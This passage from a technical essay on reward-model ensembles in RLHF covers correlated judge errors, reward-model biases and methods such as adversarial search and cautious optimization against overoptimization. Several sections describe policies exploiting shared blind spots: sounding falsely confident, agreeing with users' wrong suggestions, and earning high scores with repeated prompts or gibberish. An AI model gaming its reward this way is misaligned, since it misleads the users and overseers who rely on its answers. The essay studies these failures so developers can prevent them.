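Even on the sentence pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones. People often disagree about pairs in this task, and the doubtful majority labels that result might explain part of the correlation, but not all of it. On a task closer to reward modelling, choosing the better of two answers in 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. On that task the majority vote was right 92.7 percent of the time and the best single judge 95.5 percent, although a developer would need the correct labels to know which judge was best.

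Language models other than these nine also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture.

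Random choice is a low baseline for how often models share errors, because the people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the measured rate of shared errors, because two models that both find the true answer would be marked as making the same error. This would happen most often to the most accurate models, so the trend with accuracy is less certain than the finding that errors are correlated.

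Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges of the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. This effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. An evaluator that resembles the members of an ensemble can likewise miss the ensemble's errors.

### Would more varied members be enough?

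Developers could argue that these ensembles were not varied enough, and that members from different model families, with different preference data and training methods, would share few errors. Some evidence supports this. Pretraining diversity improved the T5 ensembles. The agency and communion biases of Llama and Gemma reward models also lean in different directions, so an average of the two would be more moderate than either.

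Reward models can also err in opposite directions on length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model built on DeBERTa and four newer ones built on Llama or Qwen. Each model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, with the correct solution written in either a concise or a padded version. The DeBERTa model picked the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models picked it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Averaging an old model with a new one would cancel part of both errors.

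On other features, all five models erred in the same direction. They preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Fein and colleagues also took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user, and the models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. A policy optimized against the average of the five models' scores would still learn to sound certain and to agree with the user. Three of the five come from one developer and share a training pipeline, but the other two, from different developers, had the same faults.

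Drawing members from different families also helped surprisingly little in Kohli's data. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. An unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 2.3 independent ones at the first correlation and 2.6 at the second. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different families, with the Claude and Gemini judges highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 2.2 to 1.9, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Family mattered more on RewardBench, where correlations were 0.11 higher within families than between them. However, the panel had only two pairs from the same family, so these comparisons are rough.

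The evidence therefore favours varied members over similar ones, but gives no reason to expect shared errors to disappear. Adding members can only shrink the set of answers that every member overrates, and under the minimum rule those are the only answers whose combined score is too high. Optimization selects for exactly these answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that repeated optimization against one panel can expose the blind spots its members share. It recommends checking whether answers that exploit one evaluator also exploit the others, which agreement within the panel does not show.

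The members' training data probably matters more than who built them. Suppose a developer adds a fourth reward model to the three in the list example and trains it on comparisons that vary the number of list items. It learns the right value, w = 0, and scores answer B at 1. The mean score for B falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and the median from 3.0 to 2.6. Both rules still select B over A, which scores 2, because the three original models outweigh the new one. The minimum falls to 1 and the mean minus the standard deviation to about 1.5, so these two cautious rules now select A. Training all four models on the new comparisons would correct the choice under every rule and make the ensemble unnecessary for this error.

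## Using disagreement to decide where more information is needed

The fourth reward model in the list example helped because its developer had trained it on comparisons that varied the number of list items. Those comparisons provided information about people's preferences that no combination of the other three models' scores could. Disagreement between reward models can help a developer decide which comparisons to collect, but it can't replace the information they provide.

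### What disagreement proves

If two reward models give different score differences for the same two answers, at least one of them is wrong. A short identity shows how wrong. Let d_1, …, d_J be the score differences that the members of an ensemble give for one pair of answers, m their mean, and d* the true difference. Then

average of (d_j − d*)² = (m − d*)² + average of (d_j − m)².

The left side is the members' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which a developer can calculate without knowing d*. Since (m − d*)² is never negative, the average squared error is at least as large as the disagreement.

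The three reward models with w = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 put answer B ahead of answer A by 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 points. Their disagreement is 0.43, so their average squared error is at least 0.43 whatever people prefer. If people value each list item at 0.5 points, the true difference is 1.0 and the error is 0.43. If people don't care about lists, the true difference is −1.0 and the error is 4.43. Disagreement therefore gives a lower bound on the error but no upper bound, and when the models agree, the lower bound is close to zero.

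The identity doesn't show which member is wrong. To find out, the developer has to ask people, and disagreement helps decide which comparisons to ask about. Suppose one reward model gives an answer a 90 percent chance of winning a comparison and another gives it 10 percent. Whichever answer a person picks, that choice is nine times as probable under one model as under the other, so a few choices show which model fits better. If both models give 90 percent, a person's choice can't distinguish between them, though a run of unexpected choices could still show that both are wrong. A developer who asks only about comparisons where the models disagree will rarely collect that evidence.

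### An early failure

Labeling comparisons takes enough time to make careful selection attractive. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work at five minutes each. They tested whether an ensemble could choose better comparisons than random selection would, more than a year before the T5 experiment.

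Gleave and Irving's main ensemble consisted of reward models with 417 million parameters, all built on one pretrained network. Each member had its own random head and learned from its own random half of the comparisons. The program could reveal 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step, it drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one. Gleave and Irving tried three rules for choosing that one: the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most, the one to which a randomly picked member gave the highest reward, and the one whose predicted outcome was closest to even. Over five training seeds, none of these rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

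The weakness of the last rule is that a prediction near 50 percent may mean either that the reward model has too little information or that people are split, in which case another label is mostly noise. Disagreement between ensemble members should separate these cases, so its failure needed another explanation.

Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the true preferences, and measured an ensemble's error against them. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even in the larger ensemble, disagreement accounted for only about 13 percent of the variation in error rank. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they came from one pretrained network, and suggested pretraining several smaller networks instead. The T5 experiment later found that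 reward models from different pretraining runs do disagree more, but it didn't test whether their disagreement is a better guide to what to label.

The test was also hard for any selection rule because the program could choose only among existing pairs of summaries and could not construct a pair to settle a particular question.

### Searching for disagreement

Disagreement was far more informative about answer quality when researchers trained a policy to produce it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same preference data with different seeds. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and measured quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers from the starting policy and −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to seek disagreement. Part of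 this difference may come from the wider range of values in the second set, since a correlation is usually weaker when one of the quantities hardly varies. But training for disagreement did find bad answers that the first reward model scored highly.

The procedure, which they call Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Choose a reward model to improve (the target) and a second one to compare it with.
2. Train a policy to write answers that the second model scores very low, while the target scores them above its average for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The second model's score counts 8 to 12 times as much as the target's.
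3. Keep the answers on which the gap between the models is unusually large, more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that the target scores above average, and record the ordinary answer as the preferred one.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, retrain the target from scratch, and repeat. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

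Reinforcement learning against the retrained reward models could run about three times as long before overoptimization set in. In the test with the 70-billion-parameter judge, peak quality rose only slightly, so the gain was mostly in stability. Adding about a thousand pairs made a large difference under optimization but raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. This is what one would expect if the original comparisons had left scores under optimization undetermined.

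Nobody checks the added labels. The procedure assumes an answer is bad if the two models disagree strongly about it and the second scores it low. This is often right. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked three published reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters, human annotators confirmed between 79 and 100 percent of the attacks. One of the models gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. But the second model can also be wrong. If the target has correctly learned to give high scores to an unusual kind of answer and the second model hasn't, the procedure trains the target to score it low. Having people check the 1,000 pairs first would cost little compared with the original dataset.

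The search also misses errors that both models make. Suppose the target adds 0.7 points per list item and the second model adds 0.3, while people don't care about lists. If the search policy's reward subtracts ten times the second model's score from the target's, each extra item changes that reward by 0.7 − 3.0 = −2.3. The policy learns to write fewer lists, although both models overrate them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The method also took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another.

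### Optimizing cautiously instead

A developer who can't collect new labels can try to keep the policy away from answers whose scores are uncertain. The ten heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained gave widely different scores to the same answer, and their proposal is to put that spread into the KL penalty. For each answer y, the policy's training signal becomes

score(y) − σ²(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

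where π₀ is the starting policy and σ² the variance of the reward estimate. Making an answer ten times as probable costs 2.3 points if the variance is 1 and 9.2 points if it is 4.

In one example, a policy chooses among three options and starts by choosing each equally often. The worst option has the noisiest score, so it often looks best. In simulations, ordinary optimization left the policy worse than it started 39 percent of the time, compared with 0.15 percent for a cautious method that takes the variance into account. The cautious policy is provably no more likely than the ordinary one to end up worse than the start, provided that its limit on how far it can move from the start is at least as tight. In experiments with language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the true reward of eighty cautious policies varied less from run to run than that of eighty ordinary ones.

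The penalty reduces the gain when the scores are accurate. The three-option example also favors the method, because the noisiest option is the worst. If it had been the best, the penalty would have discouraged the policy from choosing it. The theory assumes that errors average zero and are independent across answers, so it does not cover a shared error such as overrating every list.

Lazzati and Metelli apply their worst-case rule to the whole feasible set. They choose the policy whose largest possible loss over that set is smallest:

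minimize, over policies π: the maximum, over all fitting rewards r, of loss(r, π).

Here the loss is the best achievable reward under r minus the reward π achieves. In the list example, suppose the developer knows only that w lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Then answer A is worth 2, and answer B is worth anything from −1 to 3.

| Policy | Loss if w = −0.5 | Loss if w = 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
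| Always A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A three quarters of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Even the best available policy, the mixed one, has a worst-case loss of 0.75, which Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. The developer can use this number to decide whether to collect more labels, because it shows how much they could lose by not knowing w. If twenty well-chosen comparisons narrowed w to between 0.4 and 0.6, B would be better for every remaining value and the uninformativeness would fall to zero.

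The cautious choice can give up a lot of reward in the cases that turn out well. If w is 0.5, the mixed policy still gives the worse answer three quarters of the time. The calculation also needs bounds on w from outside the data, because without them no policy has a finite worst-case loss.

In principle, this approach can guard against an error that every trained reward model shares, if the set contains the true reward. But nobody can list all the reward functions that a large neural network could fit to its data, so a developer would have to use a handful of trained models instead. The three models from the list example all favour B, so the worst-case loss of always choosing B appears to be zero, but the loss is actually 1 if people don't care about lists. Even the complete set may not contain the true reward if people chose for reasons that the assumed model of their judgments leaves out.

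Two methods from 2026 use less compute or a simpler procedure to be cautious about uncertain scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a single reward model. For each answer, it computes the smallest change to the head's weights that would move the answer's score across the average of its group, and it gives less weight to answers for which a small change is enough. In most of the paper's tests, this beat an ensemble that penalized disagreement. However, it accounts for uncertainty only in the head, not in the pretrained representation. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate parts of the preference data and favours answers to which all of them assign high probability.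 It improved on ordinary DPO with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. If every part of the data leads the policies to overrate an answer, the method can still favour it.

### Asking people about the policy's own answers

The most direct way to expose a shared error is to show people what the optimized policy writes. Developers repeatedly train a reward model, optimize the policy against it, and collect human choices between the new policy's answers. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), this loop has worked in practice for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models.

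Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of each round. They ran four rounds of 1,000 prompts each, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, a 410-million-parameter policy, and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, but for most variants the gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones, partly because it used more data.

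Old answers are also useful. Suppose the policy has learned to put four list items in every answer. Two fresh answers then have the same number of list items, so comparing them gives no information about w, just as in the original data. Some raters need to see an answer with a list beside one without, and the starting policy or an earlier round can supply the answer without a list.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that disagreement can guide the choice of which comparisons to label. The policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and a reward model with 100 extra heads predicted the outcome of every possible comparison among them. The program requested a label for the pair on which the heads' predictions varied most, and updated both models after every 64 prompts. With fewer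 than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. Updating on fresh answers with randomly chosen pairs clearly beat the ordinary method, and choosing pairs by disagreement added another large gain. The paper also projects that a million labels would match a billion used in the ordinary way, but this is far beyond the measured range.

In one example of selecting pairs by disagreement, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater has to choose between different answers.

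These heads share one network, much like the ensembles that failed in 2022, but other differences may explain the different result. Each head contains a random part that never trains, which keeps the heads' scores different until training on comparisons brings them closer. The program also chose among 120 new pairs per prompt, while Gleave and Irving's chose among 16 old ones, and success was measured by the policy's win rate instead of the reward model's accuracy. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered most.

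A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices in Asghari and colleagues' experiment and also judged the final policies. Like Coste and colleagues' test, this one was favourable because the labels contained random noise but no systematic mistakes by the judge's own standard. At Gleave and Irving's five minutes per comparison, 20,000 human choices would take one person nearly ten months, and 200,000 would take eight years. Raters would also have to be available throughout training, since each batch of choices shapes the next batch of answers. Ackermann and colleagues cite the cost and delay of fresh labels as their reason for reweighting old ones.

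If two reward models disagree about which of two terrible answers is worse, labeling that pair won't help, because the policy will write neither answer. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proposes collecting preference labels only for the score differences that matter most for improving the policy. For a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers, the paper bounds the total quality lost over T rounds by a term that grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β sets the balance between pursuing reward and staying close to familiar answers. With β = 1 the exponent is 2/3, so the bound on the average loss per round shrinks as T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

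Fresh labels can even do harm if the reward model is too simple. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), a neural network learned from exact quality scores for the policy's latest outputs. The policy first moved towards the best output and then drifted away. The network had two layers of 32 units and trained on only the 50 most recent examples, so it presumably lost accuracy elsewhere each time it adjusted to the policy's current outputs. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true quality, and a larger one helped considerably.

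Gauthier and colleagues suggest a correction that uses disagreement between successive versions of the same reward model. The simplest form takes the change that the latest retraining made to each answer's score and adds it to that score again. If a score has just fallen because people judged the answer or similar ones worse than the model had predicted, the correction lowers it a little further. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, a version of this correction won 54.6 percent of decided comparisons against the ordinary loop. A version with direct access to the simulated preferences won 63.2 percent.

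Retraining a reward model without new labels costs even less. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations and updates it at every step. The reward model labels the training pairs itself, with its highest-scoring answer as the winner and its lowest-scoring one as the loser. This raised win rates on a dialogue benchmark by 5 to 8 percentage points, so a reward model can apparently get more out of the preferences it has already learned. But if it overrates lists, it will label a list as the winner, and the update will strengthen the mistake.
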